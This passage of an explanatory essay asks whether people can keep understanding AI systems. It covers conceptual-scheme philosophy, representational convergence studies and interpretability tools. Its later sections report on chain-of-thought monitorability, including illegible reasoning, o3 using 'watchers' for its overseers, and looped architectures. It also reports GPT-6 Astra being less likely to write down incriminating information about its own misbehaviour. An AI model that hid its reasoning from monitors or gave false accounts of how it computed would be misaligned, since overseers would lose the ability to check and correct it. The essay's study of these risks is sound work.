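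An interpreter would not solve the problem. Davidson imagines that we can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian ourselves. If a Saturnian told us it was translating Plutonian, we would have to wonder whether we had understood the Saturnian.

Many philosophers have replied that things can exist even if people cannot recognise them. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel imagined a society whose members never develop beyond a mental age of nine. One of their philosophers could wrongly conclude from Davidson's argument that no ideas were beyond their reach.

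AI also gives people a kind of evidence that Davidson did not consider. If a program kept designing drugs that worked, and nobody could translate anything inside it, people would have good reason to think it had detected something real. Davidson could answer that the program was not thinking, just as natural selection does not think when it produces a wing. His argument might then hold, but the program would be no easier for people to follow.

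Translation can also work better in one direction than in the other. Davidson mentions this possibility but sets it aside. *Schemes and Rudiments* argues that his requirement that all languages be translatable into one another conflicts with how people learn language and how languages evolve. An adult can understand nearly everything a two-year-old says, but the child can't put most of what the adult says into their own words. People working with a much more capable AI could be in the child's position.

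### Partial failures of translation

Davidson accepts that translation can fail in places, as when one language has a word with no equivalent in another. People can recognise such a gap because they can translate so much of the language around it. But he denies that these failures show that the speakers have different conceptual schemes, because no evidence could settle whether they differ in their concepts or only in their beliefs. Suppose an AI calls a bridge design safe and the engineers disagree. The AI may believe something different about the bridge or mean something different by "safe". In either case, the engineers would need to find out why it disagreed.

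The untranslatable concepts that Pierucci and colleagues want to look for would be partial failures of this kind, and Davidson's argument does not rule them out. The argument does make a completely alien language model hard to imagine, but a model that can discuss bridges in fluent English is already far from completely alien.

But partial failures may not stay small. According to *An anthropomorphic AI dilemma*, an idea's meaning depends on the thinking around it, so even single ideas become hard to interpret if much of that thinking is alien. Davidson relies on the same connection when he argues that people can make sense of a disagreement only if they agree about most other things. His argument is reassuring if people and AI systems share a large background, but much less so if that background shrinks as the systems develop.

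### Does human understanding have a limit?

The physicist David Deutsch thinks people can understand anything that has an explanation. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people universal explainers, by analogy with universal computers. A pocket calculator can do only what it was built to do, but a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can run any program that another computer can. Deutsch believes people have crossed a similar threshold. A more advanced mind might think faster and remember more, but in his view people could make up the difference with tools and eventually understand any of its ideas.

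Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply this idea to AI. Like Pierucci and colleagues, they start with the concepts that a machine has and people lack. People could learn some of these with effort or a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve the term "alien concepts" for those that affect what the machine does but that people can never understand.

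Ayonrinde and Jaburi then state a principle of explanatory optimism. The strong version is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence, and the weak version is that they can understand most of it. Both versions apply only to intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class", a term they leave for later work to define. Without a definition, the principle is hard to test, because a defender could claim that any AI people failed to understand belongs to a higher class. They present the principle as a conjecture and do not argue that it is true, but they say that interpretability research depends on at least the weak version.

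Another part of their paper offers some support for optimism, based on the same regularities that weaken Yampolskiy's argument about compression. For example, one equation and a starting position are enough to reproduce a table of thousands of pendulum positions. But short descriptions are not always understandable. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi say, compressing a computer file does not obviously make it easier to understand.

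The philosopher Colin McGinn takes the opposite view from Deutsch. In a 1989 paper on consciousness, he called a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand that theory. Monkeys can grasp things rats can't, and people can grasp things monkeys can't, so McGinn sees no reason to assume people can grasp everything. He thinks there is a natural explanation of how brains produce consciousness, but that human minds are closed to it.

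A defender of Deutsch can reply that monkeys don't construct explanations, so their limits are weak evidence about creatures that do. That is a reasonable reply to the comparison with animals, but people may still have limits of their own. The comparison with computers doesn't rule this out either. One computer can run another's program without understanding it, and a person could work through a language model's multiplications by hand without understanding the model.

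Time is a more practical problem. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's strong principle assumes that people have enough time, good explanations, memory aids and other tools. A person working through one step a second, without sleep, would need nearly 32 years to follow just a billion of the computations behind a single word. Good explanations leave out almost all of these steps, but new ideas also take time to learn. A concept that takes 40 years to master is within human understanding in Deutsch's sense, but an engineer who has to approve a design within a week can't use it. If AI systems formed new concepts faster than people could learn them, people would fall further behind even if they could learn any one of them.

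### What models inherit from human text

A more down-to-earth reason for optimism is that language models learn from human writing. Microsoft's *Extending Human Intelligence Through AI* (2026) develops this argument using the work of the philosopher Edmund Husserl. People walking around a cup experience it as the same cup although its appearance keeps changing. Words such as "red", "round" and "larger than" describe stable features of this kind. Language therefore stores much of what people have learned from experience, and a model trained on it learns how human concepts relate to one another.

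Microsoft's article also draws the stronger conclusion that language models can't generate genuinely new relations between concepts, because they only extend patterns in text, whereas experience continually corrects people's beliefs. It calls this a structural limit, not merely an engineering problem. If that were right, models would be very unlikely to develop untranslatable concepts.

The stronger conclusion is hard to reconcile with what models have since done in mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro produced a proof on a subject that goes back to a 1935 paper by Paul Erdős. All earlier work had moved the problem from analysis into probability, which seemed natural. The model stayed within analysis and used the von Mangoldt function, a well-known tool in the study of prime numbers. This was a new connection between existing ideas. But the proof is also consistent with the weaker claim that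 models work with inherited concepts, because its ingredients were familiar and mathematicians could explain what was surprising about it.

Reinforcement learning undermines Microsoft's argument more directly, because it trains models to do more than extend patterns in text. R1-Zero learned from whether its answers were right, and a model learning to write software can check whether its code runs. This gives models a source of correction outside human writing, which weakens the case for a structural limit. It also weakens the reassurance that such a limit would keep machine reasoning understandable to people, since training can now favour a method that no person has written down.

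Even so, reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already does at least occasionally. If all 16 of R1-Zero's answers to a question were wrong and earned the same score, none would be better than the group average, and the model would learn nothing from the comparison. Early successes therefore have to come from methods that a model trained on human text can already use. But each round of training starts where the previous one finished, so small changes can add up to a large one.

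AI agents can also gradually lose the human language they started with, as happened when Lee, Cho and Kiela rewarded agents only for success at a task. Neither this result nor R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese shows that the underlying concepts changed, because people can express familiar thoughts in strange words. A better test would compare the patterns inside one model before and after long reinforcement learning, and measure whether the patterns people can name matter less afterward.

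Some AI systems never learned from human text. AlphaZero, for example, learned chess by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. Grandmasters have still learned some of its concepts, probably because they and the program had to deal with the same game. The natural abstraction hypothesis therefore becomes more important if reinforcement learning does erode what models inherit from human text. But the hypothesis is most reassuring when real-world results correct the model, because a flawed scoring program can reward concepts that fit its flaws.

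### Asking questions

People also cooperate without seeing how anyone's mind works. In an article for Warwick Business School, the behavioural scientist Nick Chater points out that a human brain has around 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, and that people can't inspect their own brains, let alone a colleague's. Instead, they ask for reasons, change an assumption and ask again, point out contradictions, and come to trust each other over many exchanges. Chater wants people to question AI systems in the same way, before release and throughout their use.

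Chater acknowledges that people understand one another more easily because they share an evolutionary history and have similar bodies, so they can expect other people's goals and experiences to be roughly like their own. A model's stated reasons may have no reliable connection with what it computed, as when Claude said that it had carried the 1. Chater replies that people also make up plausible reasons after the fact without realising it. Questioning still works because people can test the first answer instead of accepting it. Someone who doubted Claude's account of its arithmetic could give it harder sums and see whether its mistakes were typical of carrying or of estimating.

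In some ways an AI is easier to question than a person. A tester can ask a model a question a hundred times from a fresh start, changing one detail each time, whereas a person remembers the last question and may adjust the next answer to match. But Chater concedes that a sufficiently capable system could pass every check and still be unreliable, or could be deliberately deceiving the questioner, so he thinks studying a model's internal workings still matters for safety.

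Questioning also depends on knowing what to ask, which would be difficult with a concept that nobody had named. A physics student can't read the teacher's brain, and at first may not know enough to ask a sensible question, but a good teacher notices where the student is lost and tries another explanation. An AI system that did this honestly could help people learn concepts they would never have found by inspecting its activations.

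## Whether AI representations become more or less like human ones as models improve

The two cases lead to opposite predictions about how AI representations will change as models improve. If the world determines which concepts are useful, better models should organise things more as people do, but if training rewards results however a model gets them, the most capable models should become less like people in this respect. Researchers have looked for both trends using photographs, words, chess positions and brain recordings, and have found some evidence of each.

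### How researchers measure similarity

A number inside one network has no fixed counterpart in another network, let alone in a brain, so researchers usually compare relations between items. They might show two systems the same 1,024 pictures, list the ten pictures that each system treats as most like a given one, and count how many are on both lists:

overlap = shared neighbours ÷ length of each list

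They then average this score over all the pictures. Identical lists score 1, and random lists would score about 0.01. Researchers get similar information from people by asking them which of three objects is the odd one out.

The overlap score ignores how far apart the neighbours are, and it can't show whether a system uses the grouping for anything. It also depends on which items are in the collection. If a collection contains only two vehicles, any two systems that can recognise a vehicle will pair those two vehicles, however differently the systems represent them.

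Researchers also use networks to predict measurements of people or animals. For example, they show the same images to a monkey and a network, find the weighted combination of the network's units that best matches each neuron's activity, and test that combination on new images. A good prediction shows that the network contains the information the neuron carries. But the fitting procedure can give weight to any units that improve the match, so a network may score well even if its own outputs depend on something else.

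Researchers can also compare mistakes. If two systems misidentify the same blurry photographs, they may be relying on the same features. But systems that are nearly always right make few mistakes to compare, and two systems can make the same mistake for different reasons.

### Plato, Aristotle and the convergence of models

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim that models are converging. It proposes that networks trained on pictures and networks trained on sentences will converge on a shared statistical model of the world that produced both. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside, with pictures and sentences as the shadows. The hypothesis is close to the natural abstraction hypothesis, but easier to test on real networks.

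Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models. Those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks tended to group images in the same way, while the weaker ones varied more. The researchers also used captioned pictures from Wikipedia to compare vision models given the pictures with language models given only the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its groupings agreed with those of the vision models. The researchers also confirmed an earlier finding that language models arrange colours much as people perceive them, even though the models were trained only on text.

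Huh and colleagues suggest several reasons why models' representations might converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so general-purpose systems have less room to differ. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best representation, if there is one, and networks tend to favour simple solutions. However, the highest overlap between language and vision models was only 0.16, which means that on average the two models' lists of ten nearest neighbours shared fewer than two items. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

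In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. On several common measures, even unrelated networks get a positive score, which rises with the number of units in each layer. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, so a high score by chance is more likely. Better models are usually bigger, so their scores can rise even if their representations are not becoming more alike.

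To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that each picture had the wrong caption, and recorded how high the scores went by chance. They then rescaled the real score:

corrected score = (real score − chance threshold) ÷ (maximum score − chance threshold)

Any score below the threshold counts as zero. If the real score is 0.30, the threshold is 0.20 and the maximum is 1, the corrected score is 0.125.

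Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between language ability and one widely used global measure, which compares the overall arrangement of all the items, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between language ability and the overlap in lists of each item's nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. The researchers therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, named after Plato's student, which holds that networks converge on which things are close to each other but not on one overall structure.

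In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that this correction can erase a trend because of the search for the best match among layers. When they compared fixed layers in the middle or at the end of the networks, global similarity still tended to rise with the size of the language model. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the more important distinction is between which items are related and exactly how far apart they are. The paper joins all the items into a single tree using the shortest possible links, and finds that better models increasingly agree on the links but much less on their lengths. It takes this as evidence of global convergence. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest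 neighbour, so the tree mostly repeats the local result.

A more serious problem is that 1,024 pictures may be too few to reveal disagreements. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the comparison with up to 15 million items, and the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this drop to the measure, which compares ever closer neighbours as the collection grows. But under the same conditions, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. The vision and language models still agreed on broad categories. Both grouped cars with cars, but the vision model might match cars in the same pose while the language model matched cars of the same make.

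Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the trend continued in newer models, using 55 language models in all. Recent models scored higher than their predecessors on tests of reasoning and general knowledge, but their similarity to vision models did not increase as much as the old trend predicted. The trend continued only partly when the researchers ranked models by older tests of language prediction and common sense. Models therefore still broadly agree, but there is much less reason to expect their agreement to keep growing as they improve.

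### Lions, banjos and the odd one out

Unlike these studies, *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) directly compared models with people. The researchers collected 4.7 million judgments from models about sets of three objects, drawn from 1,854 everyday things. They summarised the judgments as 66 dimensions, most of which people could readily interpret. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), these included being related to animals and having a fine-grained pattern. The dimensions also matched activity in brain regions that respond to particular kinds of things, such as faces and places. But the models were ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which are now several generations old.

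People sometimes disagree with one another in these tests, so *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) puts the best score a model could expect at about 68%. Predictions based on the concepts of LLaMA3-70B, an open model from Meta, matched many human choices but scored below that ceiling.

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison. The researchers asked 77 open models 35,000 questions each about 128 objects, such as lions, banjos and cars, and compared how the objects were arranged in each model's answers with an arrangement based on judgments by 12,340 people. Larger models were generally more like people, with a correlation of 0.45 between size and similarity to the human arrangement. But the number of parameters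 no longer made a significant difference once the researchers accounted for the models' other features. The best predictor was instruction tuning, which is training on examples of how to respond to requests.

They also tested GPT-5.4, expecting it to show roughly how human-like a very capable model could be. But some open models that score much lower on standard tests matched people's judgments more closely. An older and far simpler program, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers, also did well. Everyday similarity judgments seem to be easy to learn from text, so a model does not need much intelligence to score well on this test, and more intelligent models will not necessarily score higher.

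For a few model families, Studdiford and colleagues compared versions saved at successive stages of training, which gives some evidence on whether reinforcement learning erodes what models inherit from human text. Imitating good answers and learning from preferences between answers both made the models more like people. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the kind of training that R1-Zero had, made less difference. This is mildly reassuring, but there is little reason to expect training on mathematics to change a model's concept of a banjo, so a better test would examine the concepts it uses for mathematics.

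Some of the remaining differences are easy to understand. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) gives examples in which people paired "cat" with "meow" while models paired it with "rat". People may group words by association more often, and models by type, but a handful of examples can't establish this. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models on about 4,442 words and found that the models did worse on aspects of meaning that involve the senses and movement. People can easily follow this difference, since the models have read about roses but never smelled one.

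The strongest models of late 2026 are largely missing from this research. Their developers do not publish the weights, so outside researchers can ask these models questions but can't examine their activations.

### Chess concepts without human games

Language models learn from people, so we should expect their representations to somewhat resemble human ones. AlphaZero is a harder test because it learned chess only by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained probes to look for human chess concepts in the network's activations. These ranged from simple concepts, such as whether a player has a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop from advancing), to broader ones, such as how freely the pieces can move or which side is better overall.

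The probes found many of these concepts. For many of them, the probes were more accurate on the network's internal layers than on its input, the description of the board, so AlphaZero had computed something related to the concepts. Early in training, its evaluations depended mainly on which pieces each side had. King safety and piece mobility became important only later. Beginners learn about these factors in roughly the same order, though AlphaZero's choice of opening moves did not simply follow the history of human play. A second training run developed the concepts in a very similar way.

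This is good evidence that a shared problem can lead very different learners to some of the same concepts. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge two limits. The probes showed that activations varied with human concepts, but not that AlphaZero used those concepts to choose its moves. They also recovered the concepts incompletely, so AlphaZero's version of king safety may not quite match a grandmaster's. Probes for human concepts would also miss any concepts AlphaZero had invented, and other researchers have since looked for those.

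### Better vision, less human strategies

For several years, networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at predicting the activity of neurons in the visual system. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) shows that this relationship has reversed. The paper compares networks' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of naming the object in a photograph, with how well they predict the responses of neurons in a high-level visual area of the monkey brain. Predictions improved until accuracy reached about 70%, when networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses, but more accurate networks have done worse.

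The researchers found the same reversal when they compared hundreds of networks from the past decade with a second set of recordings. EVA-02, a 2023 network that recognises objects better than people do, matched the neurons only as well as MobileNetV3, a 2019 network. Higher accuracy and more training data went with a better match among the less accurate networks, but neither these nor any other design feature explained the differences among the more accurate ones.

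They also compared the parts of photographs that volunteers marked as helping them recognise an object with the pixels that most influenced each network's decision. The network that best matched people captured about half of the variation in the volunteers' markings. Agreement dropped sharply in more accurate networks, which relied more on backgrounds, textures and even watermarks.

This is the clearest evidence that improvement can make a system less human-like. It is less certain that improvement also makes the system harder to follow. A person would not normally identify an animal by a watermark, but can easily understand that strategy once someone points out the watermark. Linsley and colleagues say that other strategies are often inscrutable, and one that relies on a subtle statistical pattern spread over a whole image could well be inscrutable.

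The divergence also depends on how developers train the networks. When the researchers rewarded networks for relying on the same parts of an image as people, the networks made more human-like decisions and matched the monkey neurons more closely. This suggests that developers have some control over how far AI reasoning diverges, at least in vision.

### Too good at guessing the next word

People read unexpected words more slowly. Researchers can measure how unexpected a word is with a language model, using a quantity called surprisal:

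surprisal = −log₂(probability of the word, given the text before it)

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. If a model's word probabilities resemble a reader's expectations, its surprisals should help predict how long the reader looks at each word.

At first, better language models predicted reading times more accurately. But *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) found that in two families of models, each increase in size made the predictions worse. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) then traced much of the problem to the amount of training. Most models predicted reading times best after training on about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and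 then their predictions began to get worse. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports a similar pattern in brain scans.

The pattern is not universal. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Chinese models of five sizes on the same text and tested them against three sets of eye-tracking data. For a detective novel, the larger models predicted reading times better. For news reports, the middle-sized models predicted total reading time best, and for encyclopedia-style passages the largest model did much worse than the smallest. The largest had 1.4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

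Larger models probably diverge from human readers partly because they have learned more. They predict rare words and names unusually well, so reading times estimated from their predictions are too short for these words. Similarly, the word "gluon" surprises a physicist less than it surprises a novice, but the novice can still learn what it means. Zhu and colleagues note that earlier researchers ruled out a simpler explanation, that the larger models had already seen the test passages.

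Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, offer another explanation. A reader's eyes usually leave a word within a quarter of a second, often before the brain has fully worked out how it fits with what came before. Reading times may therefore depend mostly on simple statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the previous one. In their tests, models matched reading times best at about the stage of training when their predictions most resembled these statistics. If this is right, the larger models match reading times less well because their predictions resemble these statistics less, and that is little evidence about whether people could follow their reasoning.

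### The same concepts, a different method

Even when a model and a person share concepts, they may use them differently. The best worked-out example is still from Anthropic's 2025 study, in which Claude added 36 and 59 by roughly estimating the sum while separately calculating its last digit.

Both routes are needed to produce the answer. Suppose the first narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, and the second determines that it ends in 5, because the numbers being added end in 6 and 9. The only number in that range ending in 5 is 95, so the two routes together give the answer without carrying.

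Most of the usual measures could miss this difference. People and the model might agree completely about which numbers are alike, and they both get 95. Their mistakes could reveal the difference, but only over many sums. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85, while a bad estimate could just as easily give 105 as 85. The researchers found the two routes by tracing the computation inside the model, not from Claude's own account, which described the school method.

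### Putting activations into words

Tracing a computation takes skilled people a long time, so researchers have built tools that turn activations into ordinary language. One is the Natural Language Autoencoder, which has two halves. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the first as a copy of the model that takes in an activation in place of a word and writes an English description of it. The second half tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. According to Pierucci and colleagues, the accuracy of the reconstruction measures how much information the description preserves.

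An accurate reconstruction does not guarantee a good explanation, as the title of the 2026 paper suggests. A library's shelf mark identifies a book exactly, but a reader can't learn from it what the book argues. The two halves could also develop a private code. They train together, so their English could drift away from ordinary usage, as the language of Lee, Cho and Kiela's agents did.

One way to guard against this is to check the descriptions against known facts. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes such a test for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The researchers give the model blog posts, old books and essays in English, and check whether descriptions of its activations reveal the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essay writer's native language. They also ask the model directly, with 32 different wordings, to check that the descriptions reveal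 information its answers do not. A tool that passes this test can recover knowledge that is missing from the model's answers. But people already have words for ages, periods and languages, so passing would not show that the tool could describe a concept people have no words for.

Gurnee and colleagues use a different method, which Pierucci and colleagues summarise. For each word, it finds the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word later. Gurnee and colleagues call the collection of these patterns J-space, after the Jacobian, a mathematical table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The "spider" pattern that was active while Claude worked out a number of legs is one of them.

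J-space contains what a model is in a position to say, but leaves out activity that affects the answer without itself being put into words. The step that combines a rough estimate with a last digit might be activity of this kind, which would help explain why Claude didn't report it. Both tools are therefore better at revealing thoughts that a model could express but hasn't than thoughts it couldn't express.

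### Why agreement among models is not enough

Even if future research fully confirmed the Platonic hypothesis, and all capable models came to represent the world in the same way, people might still be unable to understand them. Pierucci and colleagues point out that whether models share a representation is a separate question from whether people can interpret it. For example, every accurate vision model could detect the same faint texture, but people might be unable to see it and have no name for it.

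Agreement might not even show that the models were right. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to treating convergence as evidence of a single underlying reality, because models, which often learn from much the same internet data, may be picking up the same accidental correlations. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that models may also converge because many developers set out to imitate human reasoning and use similar hardware. They also limit their argument to systems that perform many tasks. A system specialised in predicting protein shapes might do better with shortcuts that no other system shares.

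Models could also converge with one another while becoming less like people. People notice only some of the regularities in the world, so a model that kept learning more of them would become more like a person at first, then less like one as it learned regularities that people miss. This explanation fits the vision studies and many of the reading studies, in which similarity to people rose and then fell. However, a network can also become less human-like by learning shortcuts, such as identifying animals by watermarks, which are a quirk of photograph collections. Either kind of learning would lower a model's similarity score, so researchers can tell the two apart only by finding out what the model has learned to detect.

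## Whether the reasoning that models write down stays readable

Most people who work with AI systems have neither the expertise nor the access to activations needed to find out what a network has learned to detect. Reading a model's chain of thought is much easier, and it is the closest thing to an explanation that the model produces while it is still working. Much of the hope that people will be able to follow advanced AI therefore depends on that text staying readable.

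### Why models began by writing in plain language

Language models learn from human writing that includes worked solutions, forum answers and lecture notes in which people explain problems step by step, so models set out their own steps in much the same way.

Models also need to write because they use the text as working memory. In an ordinary language model, each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, so a network with 100 layers can carry out about 100 steps in a row for each word. Looking back at the activations from earlier words doesn't lengthen this sequence, because they were computed under the same rule. The sequence gets longer only when the model finishes a word and that word goes back to the first layer. A model that writes 1,000 words before it answers can therefore carry out up to 100,000 steps in a row. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone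 so concerned about it?*, compares this to writing out the working for a hard mathematics problem. Korbak and colleagues argue that on sufficiently hard tasks, a model of this design has to write its reasoning down.

However, the notes only have to be useful to the next pass through the network, so people may not be able to follow them. The notes people write for themselves are often useless to anyone else for much the same reason.

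### Scoring answers and saving words

Training that scores only the final answer gives a model no reason to keep its working readable. R1-Zero showed an early sign of this when it mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025), Li and colleagues traced such mixing to this kind of training. When they forced a model to use only one language, its accuracy on a mathematics test fell by 5.6 percentage points.

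In 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, examined the reasoning of OpenAI's model o3 and found that the model repeatedly used words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "watchers" where no person would. Some seemed to have a fairly consistent use, such as "watchers", which often appeared to mean whoever was overseeing the model. In other passages, the same words came together in strings that made no sense to the researchers.

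Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) compared 14 reasoning models. All except the Claude models produced some illegible reasoning, usually followed by a clear answer. Harder questions led to more illegible reasoning. In one test, Jose removed the illegible parts and made a model answer from what was left, and its accuracy fell by 53%. Yet when a model tried the same question many times, its more readable attempts were no less likely to be right.

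These results are hard to interpret, because the fall in accuracy suggests that the model was using the strange text, while the repeated attempts suggest that it could have done as well without it. Some of the garble may be useless text that training never removed, possibly because reinforcement learning strengthens everything in a successful attempt, including words that contributed nothing. Cutting text out also interrupts the model's working, which could lower its accuracy even if the missing parts were padding. Developers could remove the garble without losing much performance if it is mostly padding, but they would have to give up some performance if it is a useful private shorthand.

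Readability is also under pressure from cost, since every word a model writes takes computing time and developers can save money by training for shorter reasoning. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, looked for signs of compression in the text that models write for users. They searched conversations, coding sessions and essays from 14 models and counted features that earlier experiments had linked to slower or more difficult reading. These included stacks of nouns ("horror movie soundtrack generator"), nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"), unusual word combinations, and verbs that normally need a living subject applied to something that isn't alive ("The whole conversation is eating its own tail").

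All nine of the more advanced models used unusual word combinations more often than people writing in similar settings. They also more often gave inanimate subjects verbs that normally require a living one. The researchers then had a program translate each sentence into Japanese and back, which roughly preserves the meaning but makes the wording more common. Most of the difficult features became rarer, especially in conversations and coding, so there had usually been an easier way to say the same thing. In the open Olmo family, the effects were smallest in the version trained only to predict text, larger in the one trained to follow instructions, and largest in the one trained to reason.

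To test whether brevity could cause this, Clark and colleagues trained a small model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. In simplified form, the reward was:

reward = score for a correct sentence − λ × length

The number λ sets the size of the length penalty. Each event had a longer and a shorter correct wording, which might differ only in whether they included the word "that". People use both, and tend to include "that" when the words after it are hard to predict. With no length penalty, some training runs produced models that never used the short wording, others produced models that always did, and the rest fell in between. Any length penalty made the model drop "that" more than 98% of the time, unless the researchers also penalised it for departing from its original behaviour, which made the change more gradual. The model also began dropping "that" from similar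 phrases it had not been trained on, but it came to favour the shorter wording in only one of four unrelated constructions.

This shows that a length penalty can unintentionally change a model's grammar. It doesn't show that length penalties caused the style of the large commercial models, whose training the researchers couldn't observe. Clark and colleagues also inferred difficulty from the features they counted and did not test how well people understood the text. The effect they describe is mild, since a sentence with too many stacked nouns takes longer to read but is still English. Developers seem able to reverse it, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features.

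### Carrying numbers forward instead of words

A bigger change would be to stop using words as working memory. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 words. By choosing one of them, it can pass on at most

log₂(100,000) ≈ 17 bits

of information, where one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question. If the model instead carried forward 10,000 internal numbers of 16 bits each, it could pass on up to

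10,000 × 16 = 160,000 bits

at each step, which is more than 9,000 times as much.

Both figures are upper limits, not measures of how much a model uses. Ordinary English carries far less than 17 bits a word because so much of it is predictable. The internal numbers also carry less than their limit, because many of them rise and fall together and small differences in their values may not affect the output. And an ordinary model can look back at its earlier activations, so it keeps some of what won't fit into a word. We therefore can't use the comparison to estimate how many thoughts a model has that it can't put into words, though it does show why an engineer might see written language as a bottleneck.

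Full neuralese would remove the bottleneck by letting a model reason for as long as it liked in numbers. Recurrent depth goes only part of the way. In our network with 100 layers, suppose the middle 20 layers ran six times before each word instead of once. The network would then have 80 layers that run once and 20 that run six times, so it could carry out 200 steps in a row:

80 + (20 × 6) = 200

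The model would still have to write down anything that needed more than 200 steps. If its middle block ran thousands of times, though, it could solve many problems without writing anything.

Looped networks appeal to developers because they can reduce computing costs. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*, cites studies in which looped networks matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Reusing layers also lets a smaller network do the work of a larger one. Developers would also gain a commercial advantage because rivals would find it harder to train their own models on reasoning that never appears as text.

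Reasoning in numbers can still involve familiar concepts, as with the small grid of numbers that meant "all clear". But words tie a model to human ways of dividing up the world, and agents rewarded only for success have already drifted away from ordinary language while still using words. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the researcher Alex Mallen, who expects models that can reason privately for long periods to develop concepts people "fundamentally don't understand". No one has yet observed this. It would be hard to check with tools that read activations through their links to words, because a model that had done most of its reasoning without words might have fewer such links.

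### The alarm over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said it was "potentially reckless", because investigators had relied on the models' written reasoning to work out what happened in the attack on Hugging Face.

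Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Hashim points out that Pachocki did not deny that Astra used recurrence. But if each of Astra's steps is at most twice as deep as GPT-4's, Astra must still write down much of its reasoning on hard problems. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's number of layers, so outsiders can't check the comparison or turn it into a figure.

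The reply reassured some critics about Astra itself. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the report "very bad if true", described the clarification as great news and said the architecture increased hidden reasoning only slightly. Another researcher, xuan, had argued from the start that a few loops have much the same effect as adding layers, which developers do anyway. This seems right for a doubling of depth. According to Kahn, several experts were more worried that other companies might copy the technique and take it much further.

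Astra's architecture was less radical than people had feared, but its written reasoning had become less informative. In March 2026 OpenAI had described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's September system card, the safety document published with a new model, as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating information about its own misbehaviour. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

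Astra has therefore become harder to monitor mostly because its written reasoning is missing information. *Astra is hard to monitor* attributes much of the decline to Astra writing less while it thinks, which leaves a reader with less evidence, though the sentences that remain may be perfectly clear. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, Google DeepMind acknowledges that its Gemini 4 Argon is also harder to monitor than earlier versions.

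### Three reasons that do not depend on the architecture

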